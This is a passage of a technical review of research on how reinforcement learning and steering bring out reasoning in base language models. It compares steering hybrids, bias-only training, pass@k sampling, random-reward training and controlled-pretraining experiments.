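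Their measure of backtracking was crude, because it counted only the words "wait" and "hmm". GPT-4o judged that about 48% of the passages containing these words were backtracking under strong steering, compared with 63% without steering. The researchers' own reading was more favourable, at about 83%. The measure would also have missed a base model that reconsidered its answer using different words. The result comes from a single pair of models and is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

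### A base model with a reasoning model as its guide

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tests the stronger claim that a base model can carry out each kind of reasoning step if something else chooses the step. The version published at ICML 2026 covers nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5 base models. Four are DeepSeek's distilled models, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with both reinforcement learning and distillation.

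The researchers first sorted reasoning steps into types. For each reasoning model, they collected about 430,000 sentences it had written, averaged the model's activations over each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The autoencoder's dictionary had between 5 and 50 entries instead of the usual tens of thousands, and at most three could be active for any sentence. These limits forced the autoencoder to group sentences into a few broad categories. The researchers then used a language model to name each category based on example sentences. The categories for the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model include "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", "Stating Known Equations" and "Answer Declarations".

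These categories are fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one 15-entry dictionary with five random seeds, on average 93% of the entries in one version had a close match in another. The category names are less certain: when a person named the 15 categories without seeing the language model's names, the two sets of names matched fully for eight categories and partly for six. Where they differed, the person's names tended to describe the subject matter and the model's names the type of reasoning, so some categories may partly reflect topic.

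Next, the researchers fitted a steering vector to each category. They had the base model read the reasoning model's solutions and noted every token that differed from the base model's own top prediction. The reasoning model's activations determined the category of each such token. Training then adjusted a vector V for each category c, along with a small network that sets the strength α, so that the base model would predict the reasoning model's token:

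h′ = h + α(h, c) · V_c

The small network reads the base model's activations, so the steering strength can vary from token to token. The network is a nontrivial addition to the base model. For Qwen2.5-32B, whose activation vectors have 5,120 numbers, the network's first layer alone has about 2.6 million weights.

The final step combines the two models into a hybrid. The base model generates the text, the reasoning model processes the text so far, and the reasoning model's activations select the category. Suppose the base model has just generated "3 × 12 = 36" in Ana's problem. The reasoning model's activations might match a category for calculation, and the hybrid would add that category's vector before the base model generates its next token. The base model would still have to produce the next step, 36 − 5, itself. Across the nine pairs, the hybrid steered between 5% and 29% of tokens on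 average.

The researchers measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning but only 11% for the distilled ones. The 11% seems to include QwQ-32B. The four distilled models alone average about 8.5%, which would put QwQ-32B at around 20%.

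#### How the headline changed

The first version of the paper, from 2025, reported that the hybrid recovered "up to 91%" of the gap. That figure came from QwQ-32B on MATH-500, where the base model scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ-32B 86.4%. The first version treated QwQ-32B as a model trained by reinforcement learning, and based its conclusion about that method largely on QwQ-32B and its base model. It also reported much better results for distilled models, with 57% to 58% of the gap recovered on MATH-500 for the two largest. It reported 82% on GSM8K, but the whole gap there was only 2.2 points.

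The two versions differ in the prompt, in how the researchers trained the vectors and in how they set the steering strength, so the drop has no single clear cause. The change in how the strength was set may matter especially. In the first version, the hybrid tried several strengths at each steered position and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability, so the reasoning model directly influenced the base model's output. In the later version, the small network set the strength.

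The later figures make it more credible that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, but the paper's own results do not support the same claim about distillation.

### How much does the reasoning model contribute?

The hybrid needs a complete reasoning model to read every token, and its vectors come from fitting that model's output, so even the 76% does not mean that base models have 76% of what reasoning models have.

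The first version argues that 15 vectors carry too little information to dictate the right tokens across hundreds of problems. But in a 500-token answer with 12% of its tokens steered, the choice of positions can carry up to about 265 bits and the choice of vector at each steered position another 234 in total, while a three-digit answer needs only 10. Nobody trained the base model to decode such a message, so the reasoning model is unlikely to pass on answers this way. It could more simply detect when the base model has made a mistake and trigger a check, in which case the ability to detect the mistake would belong to the reasoning model.

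One printed example shows how hard it is to tell which model contributed what. The problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when a certain quadratic stays between −1 and 1. The hybrid first gives an answer of 1, then writes that this seems too low, tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reaches the correct answer of 17. A category vector is the same for every problem, so it cannot contain those three numbers, which must have come from the base model. But the comment that 1 seemed too low may have come from either model.

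The prompts also widen the gap that the hybrid has to close. In the later version, the base model and the hybrid receive only the question, while the reasoning models are also told to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The researchers chose the question-only prompt so that any reasoning would come from the steering, but a base model given the same instructions as the reasoning models might close part of the gap without steering.

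Ablations in the first version help to separate the value of good timing from that of a general push. That version also used a "bias vector", fitted to randomly chosen stretches of reasoning, which should capture their common style. For Qwen2.5-32B guided by QwQ-32B, the results on MATH-500 were:

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% |
| Bias vector and random directions | 77.2% |
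| Bias vector and category vectors, chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% |

The bias vector, which was the same for every kind of step, provided 13.4 of the hybrid's 21 points on its own. The category vectors added almost nothing when the hybrid chose among them at random but about 7 points when the reasoning model chose, so timing also mattered.

The weak results for distilled models serve as a control. Those hybrids also used a reasoning model and vectors fitted to its output, but they recovered little of the performance gap, so the method evidently can't transfer just any reasoning model's performance to a base model. Its success with Open-Reasoner-Zero suggests that the base models were already close to what those reasoning models do. A stricter control would apply the method to a skill the base model certainly lacks, such as the rules of an invented notation.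 If the hybrid recovered most of the gap there too, a high score would not be evidence of elicitation.

### Why distilled models are harder to reproduce

Ward and colleagues and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* agree on the pair of models they share, though they seem to disagree about whether steering can make a base model reason. Llama-3.1-8B did not backtrack when Ward and colleagues steered it, and in the later version of *Base Models Know How to Reason*, a hybrid of Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovered almost none of the gap between the two models. Both results make sense if distillation gave the model a new response to a direction the base model already had, because steering can supply the direction but not the response.

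This would mean that distillation mostly repurposes existing representations, while reinforcement learning mostly changes when the model uses them. Differences between base models are unlikely to explain the whole contrast, since Qwen2.5-32B appears in both groups. This interpretation also agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that supervised training changes a model's features more than reinforcement learning does.

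But the hybrid may have been a poor test of distilled reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning texts they trained on at 2,048 tokens, while Galichin and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B typically thinks for about 3,900 tokens on a MATH-500 problem. The vectors' training therefore included little from the later parts of long solutions, where a model may be more likely to check its work or start again. In the hybrid built on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 82% of the steered positions on MATH-500 belonged to "Problem Restatement", which hardly distinguishes a reasoning model from other models. So the 11% is better read as a lower bound on what steering could achieve.

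### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

If a general push does most of the work, a base model might not need a guide at all. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all of a model's weights and added one trainable vector at the end of each layer:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + s_ℓ

They trained these vectors by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct boxed answers. Each vector is the same for every token and problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, they trained 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 numbers in total.

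They compared this with training all the weights and with LoRA, which trains small corrections to the model's weight matrices. The table shows accuracy on MATH problems after training on the MATH dataset:

| Model | Base | All weights | Vectors only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 24.3% |
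| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 50.4% |

The vectors matched or beat full training in six of the 16 combinations of model, training data and test, and never fell more than 7 points behind. They may have won some of these comparisons because full training was badly tuned. Both lighter methods beat full training on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Sinii and colleagues acknowledge trying only a narrow range of settings.

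The base scores near 1% almost certainly reflect formatting, because an answer without a box counted as wrong. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, untrained Llama-3.1-8B solved 18.7% of MATH-500 problems with four worked examples in the prompt. The trained vectors brought it to 22.1% on a MATH test, so examples alone might have achieved most of that gain. The comparison is rough because the sampling settings differ.

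#### Does a constant vector amplify or install?

Sinii and colleagues assume that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. If so, their results are direct evidence that the base models already had the skills. The assumption is partly right, because the frozen weights must still compute anything that depends on the problem, such as the 36 in Ana's.

However, a constant push can also switch on a computation that the network never performed. Take a unit that reads two features a and b, each either 0 or 1, and outputs

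ReLU(a + b − 5)

The sum a + b is never above 2, so ReLU(a + b − 5) is always 0. Adding a constant 4 to the input changes the output to ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The unit now detects this combination using weights on a and b that it already had, although it had no existing output to amplify.

A large model has many rarely active units, so training could find a vector that uses them to produce a new computation from the existing weights. To check for this, a researcher could look for ordinary text on which the base model already activates the same units. If such text exists, the vector elicits an existing computation. If the researcher finds none, the computation may be new.

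The evidence on what the vectors do is thin. Sinii and colleagues looked for the words closest to each vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These included "correctness" and "precision" in layer 17, and "because" and "therefore" in layer 30. The researchers suggest that the model checks its steps in the middle layers and connects them in the late layers. But in layer 2 the closest words were programming terms and names such as "Pelosi". The researchers also note that this method leaves out what later layers do with a vector. The layer 30 result is the most believable because few layers follow it.

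On the Qwen mathematics model, LoRA closed most of the gap to full training that remained after constant steering. This may be because LoRA's corrections depend on the current activations, so they can have different effects at different steps. The ablations of the hybrid fit this explanation, since timing added a further but smaller gain to that from general steering.

### A feature that starts step-by-step answers

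A single steering intervention at the start of the response may be enough to make a model reason step by step. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that have this effect even when the prompt asks only for the answer. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K questions with two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one for step-by-step reasoning. They kept the features whose activity at the first generated token differed most between the prompts, then tested each by steering the model with it.

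To steer with a feature, they raised its score and computed how much this changed the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂. They added only that change to the model's activations:

h′ = h + (x̂ after raising the feature − x̂ before)

This leaves out the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which would otherwise disturb the model. They did this once, at the first generated token, and let the model continue normally. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K:

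| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

In the smaller Llama model, steering lengthened the average answer from 17 tokens to 83, while the step-by-step prompt produced an average of 234. The feature's activity peaked early in the answer and then faded. The feature seems to start a way of writing that the model continues by itself.

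He and colleagues checked whether the feature represents the phrasing of step-by-step text. When they asked the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore", but without reasoning, the feature was less active than with the direct prompt. Prompts such as "Solve carefully" activated it strongly, even though they do not mention steps. This is better evidence than Galichin and colleagues had for their features, which they found by looking for words of hesitation.

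The comparison with step-by-step prompting is weaker. Qwen3-4B's 61.1% looks too low for such easy problems, because *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports that the same model scored 84.2% on the harder MATH-500 with its thinking mode off. A length limit may have cut off some answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3-4B's step-by-step answers averaged 510 tokens and barely varied in length, which would happen if most of them hit a limit of about 512. Step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy on GPQA. The researchers take this as a sign that GPQA benefits little from reasoning, but truncation could explain the drop instead.

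They also suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while it followed a step-by-step prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the answers stayed about the same length. The model therefore needs something in these features to reason correctly. Suppressing 25 random features of similar strength would help show whether the damage is specific to these features.

A difference-of-means vector between the two prompts did nearly as well as the feature on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring 68.4%, but had no effect on Qwen3-4B. The feature had an advantage because the researchers chose it partly for how well it steered.

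Most of these models had been through instruction tuning, which often includes worked solutions, so the feature could have formed at that stage. The experiment shows that a small intervention can start reasoning in a model that can already reason on request, but it doesn't show whether a model has such a feature straight after pretraining.

### Starting a base model's answer with "Okay"

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, from October 2026, does use base models, and it intervenes on the text instead of the activations. The researchers fixed the first two tokens of the answer and let the model write the rest. If x is the problem, c the opening and y the continuation, then

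p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Training can raise accuracy by making a good opening more likely (the first factor) or by improving what follows it (the second). Holding the opening constant isolates the second factor.

To find good openings, the researchers took the 20 that a model was most likely to produce and sampled 16 answers with each to 30 problems. They chose the opening whose final answers agreed most often, without checking whether the answers were right. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". The table compares it with a version that the institute trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base:

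| Benchmark | Base | Base with "Okay" opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |

Two tokens raised the score on MATH-500 slightly more than reinforcement learning did, but gave only 50–60% of its gain on the two AIME competitions. Reinforcement learning may therefore have also improved what the model writes after the opening, in ways that matter mainly on hard problems. The exact shares are uncertain because each AIME has only 30 problems, but the trained model scored higher on all four of the harder benchmarks.

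Longer answers alone don't explain why the opening helped. It raised the average length from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings lowered accuracy while producing answers twice that long. Random openings scored between 27% and 47% on MATH-500. The opening also had to come early to help. Accuracy was about 70% when the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph. When they inserted it at the start of a later paragraph, accuracy was 23% to 30%, below the 38% without any insertion.

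Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B. In Qwen3-14B, where the best opening was "Alright" and a comma, the probability rose from 0.04 to 0.58. When the base and trained models received identical text, their predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that. When the Olmo base model continued from an opening written by the trained model, it matched the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500.

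Some of what the trained model learned about openings was specific to its training prompt. With a different prompt, the reinforcement-learning version of Olmo-3-7B scored 52.8% on MATH-500, and the "Okay" opening raised its score to 77.5%. With its training prompt, the opening added only 0.3 points.

This change in how the answer begins is the simplest form of new timing. It also helps explain why a constant vector or a single early intervention can have such a large effect. Once the base model has started in the right way, it handles most later steps by itself.

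### Where the cue gets its effect

Olmo's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could look for the source of the association. Olmo-3-7B goes through mid-training after general pretraining and before any fine-tuning. In this stage it trains on selected text that includes model-written chains of thought, 83% of which begin with "Okay".

To test whether this association matters, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training set of 10 billion tokens and repeated mid-training from the same checkpoint. The model trained on the original data solved 2.4% of MATH-500 problems when its answers began with "Chicken". The model trained on the edited data solved 37.2%, close to the 38.3% the same model solved when its answers began with "Okay". In other contexts, it still used "chicken" to mean the bird and the food.

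"Okay" kept its effect even though the edited data no longer contained it, probably because the model had learned the association before mid-training. The researchers overrode this association by also replacing the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer texts. "Okay" then led the model to write a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

They made a similar edit to an instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game. After the edit, accuracy rose from 6% to 17% with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" and from 12% to 15% with "Think step by step". So once the model had seen "duck duck goose" in the right places, a phrase that describes a method of reasoning had no advantage over one that doesn't. Because these scores are low, the experiment is better evidence of what triggers reasoning than of how well the model reasons.

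In these experiments, what is "already present in the base model" includes what the model learned by imitating other models' chains of thought. Olmo-3-7B has not been tuned by reinforcement learning, but it was trained on such text, so some of what reinforcement learning elicits from it comes from this earlier distillation. SmolLM3-3B, on which the researchers repeated the edits, was also trained on such text. A base model trained without it might respond differently.

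None of the openings the researchers tried raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 above about 2% with the prompt used for Olmo. When the prompt included worked examples, every opening they tested lowered its accuracy slightly. The same base model did not backtrack in Ward and colleagues' experiments and gained almost nothing in the hybrid. The researchers suggest that Llama's training data may have contained less reasoning text or structured it differently. If so, whether steering can make a base model reason depends heavily on the data its developer used before reasoning training.

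## What sampling and controlled training show about new abilities

Unlike steering, which gives a base model outside help, repeated sampling only gives the unchanged model more attempts. If reasoning training only makes existing solutions more frequent, a base model with enough attempts should solve every problem that its trained version solves. Yue and colleagues tested this prediction in 2025, which opened the dispute over RLVR.

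### The crossing curves

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. The base and trained versions received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

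The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong AIME results, started nearly 30% ahead of their base models and still fell behind. The starting models also overtook the trained ones on code generation and on mathematics problems with images, although these starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

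The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell as training went on. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Part of the drop comes from reduced variety, since a trained model tends to repeat the same solution. But when the researchers raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling to match the base model's, it improved only slightly and still scored below the base model at large k.

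The distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by contrast, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. This difference is the main reason Yue and colleagues do not apply the sharpening view to distillation.

They also tested whether the trained model's solutions were ones that the base model might have written. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token t | problem and earlier tokens))

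T is the number of tokens, and a perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. The base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same perplexity as the more predictable of its own solutions. This test used only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Averaging over tokens can also hide an unlikely but decisive step. In a 1,000-token solution, lowering one token's probability from 1 to 1 in 1,000 raises the perplexity by only 0.7% but makes the whole solution a thousand times less likely.

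### What many attempts can and cannot establish

A correct answer among many samples may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that answered at random would have a 64% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand for problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Luck is also unlikely to explain the code results, because a program has to pass every test. So guessing probably does not explain why the curves cross, although the hand check covered few of the hardest problems, where guessing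 matters most.

A model's failure to solve a problem is also hard to interpret. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will miss it in 77% of tests with 256 attempts. If it misses the problem and training then raises its success rate to one in ten, the problem will seem to have gone from impossible to easy, even though the base model could already solve it. Repeated failures can show that sampling a correct solution takes many attempts, but no finite number of them can prove that the model is unable to solve the problem.

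The base model may compute the answer to Ana's problem, 31, differently from the trained model, so even a valid solution is not direct evidence about features.

### Problems gained and problems lost

A fall in pass@256 is a net change, so a model can solve some new problems even as its score drops. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset and tracked individual problems. Some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of previously solvable ones.

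They explain the losses by what further training can still gain. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 256 and p = 1/8, this is nearly zero because the model is already almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Yet a problem solved once in eight attempts still produces large updates, which shift probability toward the solutions the model already produces most often. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

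When Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. GRPO gets no signal from a group of identical rewards because it subtracts the group mean. Chen, Zheng and colleagues give a wrong answer a reward of −1 and skip that subtraction, so an update can still make the failed attempts less likely. Presumably that shifts probability to solutions the model had hardly tried.

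Some of the gains and losses must be noise. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average. If the same model were tested twice, with 256 attempts each time, there would be a 46% chance that it solved the problem in one test but not the other. Sampling the base model twice would show how many problems switch between solved and unsolved without any training.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a training method that protects rare correct solutions. In tests on one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, most of the method's advantage came from still solving problems that the base model could solve, which supports the idea that losing existing abilities matters.

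### Longer training and a little help from a teacher

Liu, Diao and colleagues give another reply in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that the training runs Yue and colleagues tested were too short. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarizes *ProRL* as claiming that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model misses even with extensive sampling.

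Long training runs can need adjustments partway through. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a model suddenly got much worse at competitive programming during an extended run. The researchers restored stable progress by replacing the reference copy that the model is penalized for drifting from and clearing the optimizer's memory of past updates. A run that has levelled off may therefore have reached the limit of its settings rather than of the method.

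Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the lack of training signal on problems that a model never solves. They trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they drew 256 answers per problem to find the model's current limits. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model solved only occasionally and ten that were slightly too hard for it. The model imitated these solutions before training with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

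Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the base versions failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts each, and the trained versions solved 226 of those. The trained versions left 350 problems unsolved in total, which implies that they failed on 38 that the base versions had solved.

There are reasons to doubt that all 226 needed a new ability:

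- Some of the starting scores look too low. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 problems at the first attempt, whereas *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports 84.2% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. A model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason scored only 15.2%. A tight length limit could explain this, in which case some "new" solutions may be old ones that now fit.
- The counts do not match the reported accuracies. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pass@256 implies 53 unsolved problems before training and 42 after it, but the count of unsolved problems falls from 86 to 38.
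- Because the teacher supplied solutions, the result is not evidence about reinforcement learning alone. About 60 solutions per model can't teach much mathematics, but they could teach a habit such as trying several approaches, which the teacher's instructions asked for.

### Rewards that carry no information

Mao and colleagues study what a model could already nearly do by rewarding each answer with the equivalent of a coin toss and measuring how much the model improves. They prove that these rewards carry no information about correctness, so training would be the same with any other answer key. If the model still improves, the rewards cannot have taught it which answers are correct.

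Their main model was OLMo-2 7B, whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training. The researchers trained several checkpoints for 500 steps on synthetic arithmetic word problems, once with correct rewards and once with random ones. A checkpoint from early pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, gained about half a point with either kind of reward. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, started at 2.5% accuracy and gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards but 4.3 with random ones. A checkpoint from 5 billion tokens into a further stage on selected data started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards.

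Accuracy before training would not have predicted these differences. Two checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the later checkpoint had improved only because it wrote better answers to learn from. They trained the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one from just after it on the same stored answers and random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more whichever one had written the answers (4.5 points against 0.6 in one case and 13.7 against 2.9 in the other), so the difference must lie in the models themselves.

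One test replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, one checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The model cannot have learned to solve the problems from random tokens, so this is unusually direct evidence that training elicited an ability it already had.

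The method can reveal an ability, but a weak response to random rewards doesn't mean that the ability is missing. In the 5-billion-token case, four of eight runs produced the large gains. Across the twelve checkpoints in that later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three of them. A model is unlikely to lose and regain an ability that often. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the training may only have taught the model a more reliable way of producing answers.

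### Models whose pretraining is known

With most public models, nobody outside the developer knows what the pretraining data contained. A solution that looks new may have been in that data thousands of times. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on data they control.

#### Settling on one format

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three collections of worked solutions. Two collections contained solutions in code, each collection in its own recognizable style, and the third contained solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K and recorded which style each answer followed.

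Models settled almost entirely on one style within one pass through the training problems. Accuracy rose most during this switch. In the main 150M run, pass@64 fell slightly by the end, much as Yue and colleagues found in larger models. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved some of the other styles and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1.

Reinforcement learning usually favoured the style in which the model was already most accurate, even when another was more common. One model initially wrote 62% of its answers in one code style and 28% in another, but ended up using the second, which was more accurate. Doubling the amount of the first style in pretraining made the model end up using that style instead, and lowered its final accuracy. So reinforcement learning does not reliably find the best method a model has learned.

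The choice of style can't be the whole explanation, because a model pretrained on just one collection also improved while following that collection's conventions more and more closely. Models trained on GSM8K also got better at problems from other benchmarks. These experiments measured only the text the models produced, so they don't establish whether any internal features changed.

#### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

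Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied how far reinforcement learning had to take a model beyond its pretraining. They generated word problems from diagrams of which quantity depends on which, so they knew how many arithmetic operations each problem needed (Ana's problem needs two). They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely.

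On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, the result depended on the training data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce the same improvement. These results could reconcile the findings of Yue and colleagues with those of their critics, since common benchmarks may resemble problems that base models have already been trained on, while the tasks used to argue for new abilities often do not.

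But greater reliability in each operation could produce this pattern on its own. Given 128 attempts at each problem, a model that gets each operation right 70% of the time would solve only about 10% of problems with 20 operations. At 85% per operation, it would solve over 99%.

Pretraining also had to include some simple examples from a new setting before reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to it. In another experiment, the researchers varied how often the model saw simple two-operation problems in an unfamiliar setting. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not transfer its skills to that setting after reinforcement learning. At 1% it did, with gains of up to 60 points in pass@128, even on problems with 20 operations.

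*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly reports that when a model had first learned the component skills separately, reinforcement learning made it better than the original model, even when both were given many attempts. When the model had instead memorized solutions to the combined task, reinforcement learning only made those solutions more likely.

#### Shortcuts built from known steps

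Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step a model wrote. They invented a language of 20 letters whose rules let a model, for example, expand b into dff or contract dff back into b. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer on random chains of single valid steps, then used GRPO to teach it to contract a long string to one letter. The reward depended on the final letter and the format, not on whether the steps in between were valid.

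The model could write at most 256 tokens. The ordinary step-by-step solution fits within this limit at the easiest of five levels, but it takes one more step at each higher level, so the model has to find a shortcut to stay within the limit. The researchers tested 16 problems per level. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved ten at the easiest level, three at the second, one at the third and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

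The trained model learned to merge steps. For example, it combined the rules that contract "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a" into a single step from "bae" to "a". It also carried out independent contractions in parallel. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered ordinary ones by about 12,500. By the end, most of them reused a combination the model had found earlier.

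An alternative method that only imitates the model's own successful attempts improved faster at first but then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, but far more of them were invalid. The difference follows from how GRPO treats failures. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and some shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The total push that GRPO gives the shortcut is then proportional to

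k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 successes but 9 of 12 failures, the difference in rates is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the shortcut rarer. Imitation trains the model only on the successes, two of which contain the shortcut, so the model learns to copy it.

This is the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning can produce a strategy that a base model practically never uses, but two details limit the claim. First, the base model fails at the higher levels partly because of the length limit, and it might solve the same problems if it could write more. Training added a shorter method. Second, the base model's few successes at the second and third levels also needed some kind of shortcut, valid or not, so training had occasional examples to build on.

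This training did not work on every base model. When contractions were rare in pretraining, shortcuts never became common. A control model also developed few shortcuts, although contractions appeared as often in its pretraining as in a successful model's. They appeared less often in a row, so practice in chaining steps mattered more than the number of steps.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with arbitrary tokens and taught the model their meaning through single steps. On four levels of problems too long for the step-by-step method, the model rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level within 16 attempts, and every success included at least one valid merged step.

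The merged steps also worked with new variable names, so the model had not just memorized strings. In seven of nine circuits it correctly reduced "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X, a simplification that neither stage of training had shown or required. But Qwen3-4B was surely trained on text about logic before this, so it may have recognized a familiar law despite the new names, a possibility that the invented language excludes.

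### When reasoning text drifts from ordinary language

If reinforcement learning sometimes builds new strategies, it might also change how models write in those cases. RLVR does not directly reward readable reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026) propose in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that the language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour, and stays ordinary when training can draw the behaviour out of the base model.

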